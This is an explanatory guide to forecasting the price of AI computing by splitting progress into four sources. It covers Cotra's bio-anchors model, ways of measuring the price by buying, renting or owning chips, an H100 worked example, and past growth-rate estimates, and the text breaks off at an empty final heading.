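# How to forecast the price of computing by splitting progress into four sources

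## What is being forecast, and the four sources of progress

The price of computation is what a buyer pays for a given amount of machine arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Forecasters mostly quote the inverse of the price, FLOP per dollar, so a higher figure means cheaper computation. Computation has become cheaper for as long as electronic computers have existed, and anyone who plans to use a great deal of it in ten years has to guess how much further the price will fall.

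Forecasts of the price of computing matter to AI developers because they spend so much on it. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. If the price halves, the same budget pays for twice as much computing. The price also matters to governments, because several of them impose duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train, and more developers can afford to reach that threshold as the price falls.

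### The price of computation in forecasts of AI

Much of the demand for a careful price forecast goes back to one attempt to date the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra compared two quantities. One is the computation that developers would need to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, which Cotra estimated from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The other is the computation that some developer could afford in each later year, and here the price comes in:

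affordable computation in year Y = spending in year Y × FLOP per dollar in year Y × algorithmic progress since 2020

The last factor corrects for progress in algorithms. Later algorithms need fewer FLOP to get the same result, so one FLOP in 2030 may achieve as much as several did in 2020. If spending triples, FLOP per dollar doubles and algorithms become four times as efficient, affordable computation grows 24-fold in 2020 terms. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in the price causes a tenfold error in the result.

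Cotra modeled each factor as a curve that climbs at a steady exponential rate and then flattens. For the price, Epoch AI's guide to the model describes a halving about every 2.5 years until computation is a million times cheaper. Little research supported this curve. Cotra warned that the hardware estimates were "unusually unstable" and that a talk with a hardware expert could easily change them, as Lennart Heim (2021) reports in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on computing hardware and AI.

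The price curve has nevertheless held up better than other parts of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra was close to the mark on spending and FLOP per dollar but far off on algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year where Cotra had expected about 30%. A better price forecast would therefore not have corrected the 2020 result. The retrospective also repeats an objection about prices from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra used one fixed halving time when a range of values, changing over the years, would have been more honest. Epoch AI adds that the model leaves out new kinds of computer, such as optical ones. Fixing either fault requires working out what makes the price fall.

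Better chips are only one reason training runs have grown. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI estimate that better chips account for about 27% of the growth in training computation. Using more chips accounts for 40%, and longer training for the other 33%.

### Chips, transistors and Moore's law

A FLOP is an amount of work. The first part of Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* compares such an amount to a distance, since the time a journey takes depends on the vehicle. A chip's speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Dividing a chip's speed by its purchase price gives its price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar. To convert this to FLOP per dollar, a forecaster also has to know how long the owner will run the chip and how much of its peak speed real work will use.

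Nearly all computers now calculate with transistors, which are devices that switch between on (1) and off (0). A general-purpose processor, or CPU, can run any kind of program. An accelerator is less flexible but can do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are accelerators, and they suit AI because a neural network needs huge numbers of multiplications that can be done at the same time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the same AI application can cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips. The price that matters for AI is therefore the price of computation on accelerators, which can fall even when accelerators themselves become more expensive. Epoch AI records that Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip delivers seventeen times as much computation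 per dollar.

Moore's law, which popular accounts of falling prices rely on, describes the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. He projected that the number of components would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's page on 1965. He later slowed the pace to a doubling every two years, the version people quote now. Moore was counting components on whichever chip had the lowest cost per component, which his article called "complexity for minimum component costs", a phrase reproduced in *Moore's Law proposed* by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. But neither the speed of a chip nor the price of a FLOP follows directly from the number of components.

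Heim points out that transistor counts can overstate or understate gains in speed. Designers may spend extra transistors on more memory or more processing cores, which need not make a given job any faster, and from about 2005 CPU speed grew more slowly than transistor counts. In AI, speed rose faster than transistor counts would have suggested when researchers moved neural networks from CPUs to GPUs.

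### Heim's four sources

FLOP per dollar can rise because hardware gets faster at the same price or cheaper at the same speed. Heim makes this distinction, then further divides hardware progress into three categories and a reserve for any progress they don't cover.

The first category is "additional progress in current computing paradigms". A computing paradigm is the physical basis of a computer. The current one is digital computing with transistors on semiconductor chips, and Heim credits it with the progress of the last 50 years. Heim's examples of further progress include smaller transistors, new semiconductor materials, "post-CMOS" devices (successors to the standard type of transistor circuit), faster communication between the parts of a computer, and the move from CPUs to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for one kind of job. In Bitcoin mining, for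 example, ASICs are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose hardware, and nobody can mine profitably without them. In 2021, Heim was unsure whether AI would ever settle on a fixed enough set of operations for similar specialization, but expected gains of that size if it did.

The second source, "economy of scale in the current dominant computing paradigm", mostly covers savings that arise when innovation slows down, although economists usually use "economy of scale" for costs that fall as volume rises. While new generations of chips arrive quickly, makers have only a short time to earn back the development cost of each. Once progress stalls, they can spread that cost over more years, and competition should pass the saving on to buyers. Buyers also get more computation from each chip because it takes longer to become obsolete. Heim took both effects from Cotra's report, and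 adds that electricity could then become the largest part of the cost. In Heim's summary, hardware "will first get better and then get cheaper", so the first two sources are partly alternatives. A forecaster who assumes rapid new generations up to 2040 cannot also count the full saving from long product lives in the same years.

The third source is the "introduction of new computing paradigms", meaning technologies that are not yet economical but might one day beat transistors. Heim names quantum computing, which works with quantum states, optical computing, which calculates with light, and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of nervous systems. Researchers develop these alongside the dominant technology, and Heim expects the whole field to switch once one of them is more efficient and cheaper, as it did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But Heim thought it unlikely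 that any new paradigm would matter much to AI within ten years of 2021, because all of them were far less mature than digital computing.

The last source is unknown unknowns, which Heim adds "just to be safe". Heim gives no examples, and the category by its nature hardly allows any. It has to include bad surprises as well as good ones, because an unforeseen event can also raise the price of computation.

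In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim did not estimate any of the four sources or give a method for combining them. Heim wrote that the paper outlines no concrete strategy for forecasting compute, and suggested estimating each category in later work. The closest the paper comes to an estimate is a summary of Cotra's reasoning, which uses only the first two sources and arrives at a gain of roughly 144-fold over about 20 years.

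### Why split a trend that has worked

Cotra's single curve predicted price well for the first few years, so splitting the forecast needs some justification. The best one is that several causes jointly produce a price trend, and they will not all run out at the same time. For example, AI developers used to store each number in 32 bits and now often use 8 or 4. As a rough rule, each halving doubles a chip's speed, so the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 give up to an eightfold gain. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Someone who extends the old line for another 15 years is therefore assuming that some other improvement will replace this one.

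A single trend line also hides changes in the rate of progress. Epoch AI calculates that the performance bought by an average dollar of AI chip spending grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. But it grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who fitted a line to the first period would predict much lower performance per dollar in 2030 than one who fitted a line to the second.

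Forecasting each source also requires different evidence. For transistors, there are manufacturers' plans and production costs. For economies of scale, it helps to know how long owners keep their chips and how much of the price pays for development. New paradigms have prototypes but no sales record, and past trends are little help in forecasting them. The trend over the last 50 years includes no change of paradigm, so it gives no information about how likely one is. If a forecaster instead extends the trend over the last hundred years, which includes several, and then adds further progress from quantum or optical computers, the forecast counts paradigm changes twice.

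Splitting progress into factors multiplies small errors. If a forecaster sets each of the four factors 50% too high, their product is about five times the correct value (1.5 to the fourth power is 5.06). That is a good reason to keep the single trend as a baseline and to be suspicious when the combined forecast is very different from it.

### Where borderline cases go

A forecast should count each development only once. Heim gives no explicit rule for sorting developments, but comes close in a footnote that groups CPUs, ASICs and everything between them because they all still rely on digital computing and semiconductor material. By that reasoning, a development falls under the current paradigm if transistors on a semiconductor chip do the arithmetic digitally, whatever the material, layout or wiring. If some other physical process does the arithmetic, the paradigm is new.

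| Development | What does the arithmetic | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in a new semiconductor material | Transistors | Current paradigm |
| A chip that runs only one type of neural network | Transistors | Current paradigm |
| Optical links between chips | Transistors (light only carries the data) | Current paradigm |
| Layers of chips in a three-dimensional stack | Transistors | Current paradigm |
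| A processor that multiplies numbers with light | Light | New paradigm |
| A quantum computer | Quantum states | New paradigm |
| An existing chip that sells for less after a longer production run | Transistors, as before | Economies of scale |
| A training method that needs fewer FLOP | Any hardware | Outside the price: algorithmic progress |

The rule conflicts with part of Heim's appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, which lists three-dimensional stacks, in-memory computing and optical computing as "emerging computing paradigms" to watch. Stacked chips still do digital arithmetic with transistors, so they belong to the current paradigm. In-memory computing, which does calculations where the data are stored to avoid moving them, belongs to the current paradigm when it is digital and to a new one when it calculates with continuous electrical quantities. Neuromorphic computing also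 spans both categories, because some neuromorphic chips consist of ordinary digital transistors. Keeping the whole field under new paradigms, as Heim does, causes little harm provided that the same gains are not also counted under chip design.

Some price changes involve no technical progress of any kind. A seller with few competitors can charge far more than a chip costs to make, and a shortage of memory can push prices up for years. Heim raised Nvidia's mark-up as an open question but gave it no place among the four sources, so it needs a step of its own. A full forecast then goes as follows:

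1. Choose the price measure and fix its value today.
2. Take a baseline from past trends and earlier forecasts.
3. Estimate further gains within the current paradigm, first from transistors and then from chip design.
4. Estimate how far prices will fall once innovation slows, and from what year.
5. Allow for profit margins, memory costs and shortages.
6. Test whether optical, neuromorphic or quantum computing could compete before the forecast ends.
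7. Widen the range in both directions for unknown unknowns.
8. Combine the estimates and compare the result with the baseline.

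## Choosing the price measure and the starting value

The price of computation can be measured by what it costs to buy accelerators, to rent them by the hour, or to keep them running. These prices can move in opposite directions, so whether computing is getting cheaper can depend on which one a forecaster uses. According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on new AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 bought more peak speed than in any earlier quarter since the start of 2023. Yet between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent for an H100, the Nvidia chip that led sales in 2023 and 2024, rose by almost 40%.

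### Buying, renting and owning

For a chip that a company buys, the full formula for FLOP per dollar also counts running costs:

FLOP per dollar (bought) = peak speed × utilisation × service life ÷ (purchase price + running costs)

Service life is the number of seconds the chip works before its owner retires it. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that real work achieves. For a rented chip the sum is shorter, because the landlord has already folded the purchase price, service life and running costs into the rent:

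FLOP per dollar (rented) = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly price

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Total cost of ownership is the fullest measure. It adds the rest of the server, the network, the building, staff and interest to the cost of the chip, then divides by the hours the chip is in use. Outsiders rarely see those figures. In an appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim suggests estimating them by subtracting the cloud company's profit from its prices.

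The worked example below includes electricity, although in 2021 Heim thought it fair to ignore this cost. A server with eight Nvidia A100 chips drew about 6.5 kilowatts, which cost $6,800 a year at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. That is small for one year compared with the server's purchase price of $200,000 to $300,000, but over five years it adds up to 11% to 17% of that price.

### A worked example with the H100

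Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If utilisation is 40%, the chip does about 1.43 × 10^18 useful FLOP an hour. That utilisation is realistic for a well-run training job, since Meta reported 38% to 43% for the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model.

The rents come from *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that surveys more than 100 GPU providers and renters every month. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, so the amount of computing a dollar buys fell from about 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP to about 6.1 × 10^17.

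The purchase version uses Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, an assumed service life of five years, and an assumed draw of 1.3 kilowatts for the chip and its share of the server. At Heim's electricity price, that power costs about $1,400 a year. In five years of constant work, the chip does 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP for $33,000, or 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That is more than twice what a renter got per dollar in October 2025 and three times the March 2026 figure.

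Costs that the simple formula omits probably explain most of this gap. Spread over five years, $33,000 is only 75 cents an hour, but Epoch AI's price covers the accelerator module alone. If the rest of the server and the network add 50%, and the owner pays 10% a year for capital, repaying $39,000 over five years takes about $10,300 a year. With running costs of $3,000 a year and the chip rented 85% of the time, the owner needs $13,300 a year from about 7,450 rented hours, or $1.78 an hour. These are round guesses, but they show that ordinary costs can fill the gap. An owner with exactly these costs would have lost a little at the October rent and made 57 cents an hour at the March rent.

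| Measure | Cost per hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, with electricity only | $0.75 | 1.9 × 10^18 |
| Total cost of ownership, on the guesses above | $1.78 | 8.0 × 10^17 |
| One-year rent, October 2025 | $1.70 | 8.4 × 10^17 |
| One-year rent, March 2026 | $2.35 | 6.1 × 10^17 |

Service life is the least certain input. If the chip lasts three years instead of five, the purchase figure falls by a third, to 1.2 × 10^18. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts used to criticize cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, because most observers expected H100 rental prices to collapse once newer chips arrived. In early 2026, however, some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before. A forecaster who uses rental prices doesn't have to guess the service life. But rental prices include the provider's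 profit and the effects of any shortage, so they can rise while the technology improves.

### Which rent to use

Advertised rents for the same chip vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), compiled in July, lists H100s at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. Google Cloud's list price works out to about $11.06. A forecaster who starts from the most expensive listing gets about a ninth as many FLOP per dollar as one who starts from the cheapest.

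Prices that tenants have paid are a better guide than advertised prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals from "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different samples and periods, so the difference between them does not measure the usual discount.

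Posted prices also lag the market. According to SemiAnalysis, most rental business runs on private contracts of six months or more, while companies that rent by the hour usually keep their price fixed and let occupancy vary. Their posted price stays flat for months and then jumps. The firm's own figures include a shortage that did not show up in its H100 composite, which gives the largest cloud companies extra weight. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts that composite at $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Over the same months the one-year contract price rose by almost 40%, and by February on-demand H100s had sold out.

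The length of the contract also matters. From May to November 2026, spot rents for Nvidia's newer B200 rose by 28%, while rents on 12-month contracts rose by 22% and on 24-month contracts by only 14%, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese technology news item. Longer contracts are better for a forecast of ten years or more because temporary shortages affect their prices less. The ideal measure would be the prices in the four- and five-year deals in which AI developers take tens of thousands of chips at once, but outsiders mostly have to infer those from the reported size of each deal.

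### Number formats, inflation and whose price

A count of FLOP means little unless the number format is fixed. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a price series that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers shows a doubling in FLOP per dollar even if the chips stay the same. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying speed by the number of bits. An H100 does about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second at 16 bits, and about the same at 8 bits because the speed doubles as the width halves.

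This measure gives no credit for moving to shorter numbers, even though a developer whose model works just as well in 8 bits gets twice as much arithmetic for the money. It is also misleading if designers give one format more than its share of circuitry, because the chip then scores well on arithmetic that some workloads can't use. The simplest course is to quote the starting value at 16 bits and count any gain from shorter formats once, under chip design.

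Counts of operations can differ by a factor of two, depending on the convention. The most common step in a neural network multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that some people count this as one operation and others as two. The H100 figure above counts it as two, so an estimate of how many FLOP a training run needs must count it the same way.

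Even a small adjustment for inflation adds up over a long forecast. Epoch AI's growth rate is 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars and 45% in ordinary dollars. After ten years, the first rate gives a total about 31% higher than the second. Either rate works if the spending forecast uses the same kind of dollar.

The forecaster also has to choose whose price to follow. At the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, by Epoch AI's estimate, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10^12. Part of that lead arises because Epoch AI uses the price Google pays. Google designs the TPU itself, so it pays only the cost of production plus its manufacturing partners' margin, whereas most buyers of Nvidia's chips also pay Nvidia's much larger margin. Google's price is right for forecasting what Google can afford, but an outside customer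 would probably pay more. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls, is at the other extreme, with about a seventh of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in the third quarter of 2025.

An average over all purchases suits a forecast for the whole industry, while the price of the best available chip suits a forecast for one well-placed developer. But Epoch AI's average is poor at detecting shortages because it uses a single price throughout the series for every chip except the H100 and H200, so it doesn't reflect later price cuts or surcharges on those chips.

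### What peak speed leaves out

All of these measures start from peak speed, which a chip reaches only when it never has to wait for data. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations a second but read only 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory has to perform more than 300 operations on every byte to stay busy. A language model that writes text for a single user performs about one, so it would use less than 1% of the peak speed. Operators use more of it by serving many users at once, which lets them use each byte many times. Chips also fall short of peak speed when thousands of them work together and have to wait for each other's results. Heim notes in *Transformative AI and Compute* that ten GPUs of 10 trillion FLOP/s each do not add up to 100 trillion.

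Heim concluded in 2021 that AI hardware had a "processing overhang", meaning that chips could calculate faster than their memory and links could supply data. Faster memory alone would then increase useful computation without changing the peak FLOP/s. When Nvidia replaced the V100 with the A100, for example, it doubled the speed of memory and the links between chips but barely raised the speed of 32-bit arithmetic. A price series in 32-bit FLOP/s would have missed much of the improvement.

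Chips' output can grow much faster than their peak performance. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can produce 30 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) per second as the previous Hopper generation did a year earlier. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, has only 2.3 times the peak performance per dollar of the H100, a Hopper chip. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because the first is not per dollar and includes a year of software improvements. Anyone who uses token output to measure hardware progress will count some of those software gains twice.

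Comparisons are even harder between chips of different designs. Groq's LPU, an accelerator for running language models, has no high-bandwidth memory and keeps its data on the chip, where it can move about 150 trillion bytes a second. FuriosaAI's accelerator is built around a more complex basic operation than the GPU's matrix multiplication, so equal FLOP/s figures may represent different amounts of useful work.

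Heim's remedy is to measure how long systems take on real tasks. MLCommons, an industry group, publishes the times different systems take to train set models for language and image recognition. Those times already reflect memory, links and software, and a forecaster could divide them by price. In 2021 the data went back only to 2017, which is short for a trend. A more ambitious proposal is to replace the single number with a separate projection for each type of chip, based on whatever currently limits that type's design, manufacture or use. That should help forecasters judge which designs will do well, but it does not by itself produce a price, because they still have to put the designs on a common scale before comparing their costs.

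FLOP per dollar still works for the four-part forecast if utilisation is kept as a separate number. At $2.35 an hour, a badly tuned job at 10% utilisation gets 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and an excellent one at 50% gets 7.6 × 10^17. This difference is far larger than the rise in rents over the winter. However, a constant error in utilisation changes only the starting value, not the growth rate. Better utilisation also can't keep lowering prices for decades, because going from 40% to 100% would be a gain of only 2.5 times. The more serious risk is that arithmetic keeps improving faster than memory. Utilisation would then gradually fall, and a forecast in peak FLOP/s would overstate what users get.

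### The price of a FLOP and the price of a result

Many reports that AI is getting cheaper are about the price of a given level of ability, not the price of computing. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run various language models on three standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The third test, in software engineering, had so few data points that the range of plausible values includes no fall at all.

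Hardware accounts for only a small part of this. Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open-weight models, which anyone can run and which therefore leave sellers little room for a mark-up. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware. For the science questions, the result breaks down like this:

5.3 (total) ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition between sellers)

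The hardware factor may be slightly too high. It comes from a work by Robi Rahman whose title gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost, equivalent to a 43% rise in performance per dollar. With a hardware factor of 1.3, the algorithmic factor would be about 3.5. The mistake changes little in their paper, but in a ten-year forecast it would overstate hardware progress by a factor of 2.6.

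Bills can also rise even as results get cheaper. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. Using a fivefold yearly fall in the price of results in place of FLOP per dollar in Cotra's formula also counts algorithmic progress twice.

### A starting value for late 2026

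The H100 is a reasonable reference chip because its rent has the longest public record, but the latest rents are an unreliable basis for a long forecast. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report from 22 November, describes a rise of nearly 60% in H100 rents over a year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* covers an excess of supply that developed within a few weeks. Both can be true if rents rose for most of the year and then began to fall, in which case a forecast that uses the autumn price would start near a peak.

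Averaging the rent over a year seems safer. The rents of $1.70 in October 2025, $2.35 in March 2026 and $2.74 in October 2026 come from two different indexes, but their average of about $2.26 is good enough for this purpose. It gives roughly 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. The highest rent gives 5.2 × 10^17 and the lowest gives 8.4 × 10^17.

The B200, a newer chip, gives a similar result. SemiAnalysis puts its price at $3.68 an hour around April 2026, and its peak 16-bit speed is about 2.3 times that of the H100. That works out to almost 9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 7 × 10^17 after adding the 28% rise in spot rents up to November. Starting from the H100 is therefore slightly pessimistic for a buyer who can get the newest hardware. If the starting value already includes the step from H100 to B200, treating that step as future progress would count it twice.

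## Taking a baseline from past trends and earlier forecasts

The baseline is the past growth rate of price-performance, expressed as a single number before it is split by cause. The combined estimates for the four sources of progress should roughly match it for the next few years. For late 2026, a reasonable baseline is 35% a year, which doubles price-performance every 2.3 years and multiplies it by 20 in ten years. Published estimates range from 17% to 49% a year, which compound to gains of about 5-fold and 54-fold over ten years.

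### Estimates up to 2022

In 2017 progress seemed to have slowed sharply. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, looked at the theoretical speeds of GPUs and at scores on a popular benchmark. On both measures, computing was becoming ten times cheaper about every twelve years, compared with about every four years over the previous couple of decades. Annual growth in price-performance had dropped from 78% to 21%. Grace called the data "a real mess" and warned that noise could hide a few years of progress.

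AI Impacts looked at GPUs again in 2019 and found that how fast price-performance doubled depended on the type of arithmetic. It doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit numbers when the chip multiplied and added in a single fused step.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to improve on earlier estimates by using more data. They merged two existing lists into a set of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted an exponential trend to 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. It doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of 33% a year. They suspected that the fastest AI Impacts figure was unreliable because it followed only the record holders, which left nine data points.

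Researchers had used 26 of the GPUs in the set to train well-known machine-learning models. For these, the doubling time was 2.07 years, or growth of 40% a year. The interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from the full set could be due to chance. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu pointed out that AI labs may have bought more expensive cards as their budgets grew, which would make this trend steeper even if the hardware improved no faster than before. They settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

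Two years later, in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, Rahman (2024) reached a similar figure for Epoch AI. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which projects how much computing capacity future AI systems will have, cites the same 30%.

### Newer series show faster growth

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, leaving out gaming cards. They included launch prices where they could find them. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62% a year and launch prices by 15%, so 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar grew by 41% a year. The gain in 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar was 31% a year.

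*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, fits a trend to Epoch AI's chip data and finds that the price of 16-bit speed falls by 30% a year. That is a 43% annual rise in price-performance, compared with Rahman's 30%. Measuring each chip at its lowest precision instead gives a 41% annual fall in price, or a 69% rise in price-performance.

The fastest of the main estimates is Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025, with growth of 49% a year in constant dollars and a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The studies above count every chip model once, however many the maker sold. Epoch AI weights 24 chips by what buyers spent on them:

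performance per dollar in a quarter = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total spending on them

The average can therefore rise when buyers switch chips, even if no chip improves. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and H200 accounted for about 70% of the spending in the series. By the last quarter of 2025, their share had fallen to 1%, and two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79%. Over that period, the average rose about 2.4-fold, while the H100's own price-performance rose by only 12%, all of it from a lower price and the adjustment for inflation.

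This also explains why growth in the series was so uneven. The series begins when the H100 was already on sale and ends when Blackwell had almost replaced it, so its three years mostly capture a single change of generation. The interval of 36% to 66% measures how far the quarters scatter around the fitted line, not whether those three years were typical.

The mix of chips has kept changing since the series ended. According to Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the computing power of those shipments doubled. TPUs score well in the spending-weighted series, so a 2026 update would probably show further growth.

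### Why the estimates differ, and which to use

| Estimate | Chips | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2019 | GPUs | 32-bit | 17% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
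| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | 43% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025, weighted by spending | Speed × bits, constant dollars | 49% |

Apart from the 2019 figure, the 32-bit estimates for broad sets of GPUs agree closely. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how each study treats a redesign that began in 2016. Nvidia first added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic and then, from 2017, "tensor cores", which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these changes together made Nvidia's best GPUs roughly ten times faster at 16-bit arithmetic. A tenfold gain over 18 years is equivalent to 14% a year, so without it the 16-bit rate would have been about 24% instead of 41%.

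A study can accidentally miss this gain by fitting one line to ordinary 16-bit speeds and another to tensor-core speeds, because neither slope then includes the jump between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two. Their estimate of growth in 16-bit speed is 26 to 37 percentage points higher than earlier estimates, and they attribute the difference to earlier studies separating the two kinds of arithmetic and including rarely used chips. By contrast, "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, mixes results in 16-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which nearly doubles the apparent rate.

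The 16-bit series from Del Sozzo and colleagues best matches the starting value in the previous section, but it needs a correction. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the series uses their 32-bit speeds for those years. It therefore includes a one-time doubling from the move to shorter numbers, which belongs under chip design and won't recur if the number format stays fixed. A doubling over 18 years adds 3.9% a year. Dividing the series' yearly growth factor of 1.408 by 1.039 gives about 1.355, or a baseline of 35% a year. This baseline is not adjusted for inflation, and neither are the launch prices behind it.

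The corrected estimate still includes most of the gain from tensor cores. A forecaster who doubts that chip designers will find anything comparable should go below 35%, with the 24% above as a rough floor. Epoch AI's 45% in ordinary dollars is a sensible fast case, but it covers only three years and one change of chip generation, which is weak evidence for preferring it to an 18-year record.

Any of these rates will mislead a forecaster whose workload is limited mainly by memory bandwidth. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling in about nine years. Memory speed itself doubled every 3.4 years, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a similar figure of four years for a set of 47 chips. Bandwidth per dollar grew more slowly because chips with faster memory also cost more.

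### Does progress speed up over time?

All of these studies fit a plain exponential, in which the doubling time stays the same, but some forecasters think the doubling time gets shorter. Their main evidence is a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil of computing power per dollar since 1900, which curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale. A 2023 extrapolation of that chart gave a doubling time of 0.93 years and falling. It implied roughly a 1,000-fold improvement by 2030 (an average of 2.7× a year), compared with about 10-fold (1.4× a year) for a plain exponential.

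The argument for the curve is that each technology starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off. If so, a fit to the last 15 years would describe only GPUs and miss the boost from whatever replaces them. Farmer and Lafond (2015) give the long-run pattern some support in *How predictable is technological progress?* They cite studies that find faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long periods, and acknowledge that a plain exponential may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

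The years since 2023 fit the plain exponential much better. Epoch AI's spending-weighted average rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, which matches growth of 1.4× a year. Even if the doubling time had stayed at 0.93 years instead of getting shorter, the average would have risen almost 8-fold.

Part of that gap could come from the difference in measures, since Kurzweil's chart tracks cheap computing of any kind. Its 2023 update ends with the AMD RX 7600, a $270 gaming card that offers 7.9 × 10^13 32-bit FLOP/s per $1,000. At the $40,000 price in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Nvidia's B200 offers only 5.6 × 10^13 16-bit FLOP/s per $1,000. The gaming card offers more FLOP/s per dollar but lacks the fast memory and links that large AI models need. Joining these two points would make price-performance appear to have fallen.

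A fairer test compares data-centre chips with each other and counts all the gains from using fewer bits per number, which favours the accelerating curve. At its 2023 price of $30,000, an H100 delivers about 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000 with 8-bit numbers. A B200 delivers about 2.2 × 10^14 with 4-bit numbers, a 3.4-fold gain that is still less than half of what the curve predicted.

To reach 1,000-fold by the end of 2030, the spending-weighted average would now have to grow 3.3× a year for five years, which would require a very rapid change. The slowdown that Grace measured in the 2010s is already hard to reconcile with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. But three years is too short a period to settle a claim about a century.

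### How earlier price forecasts did

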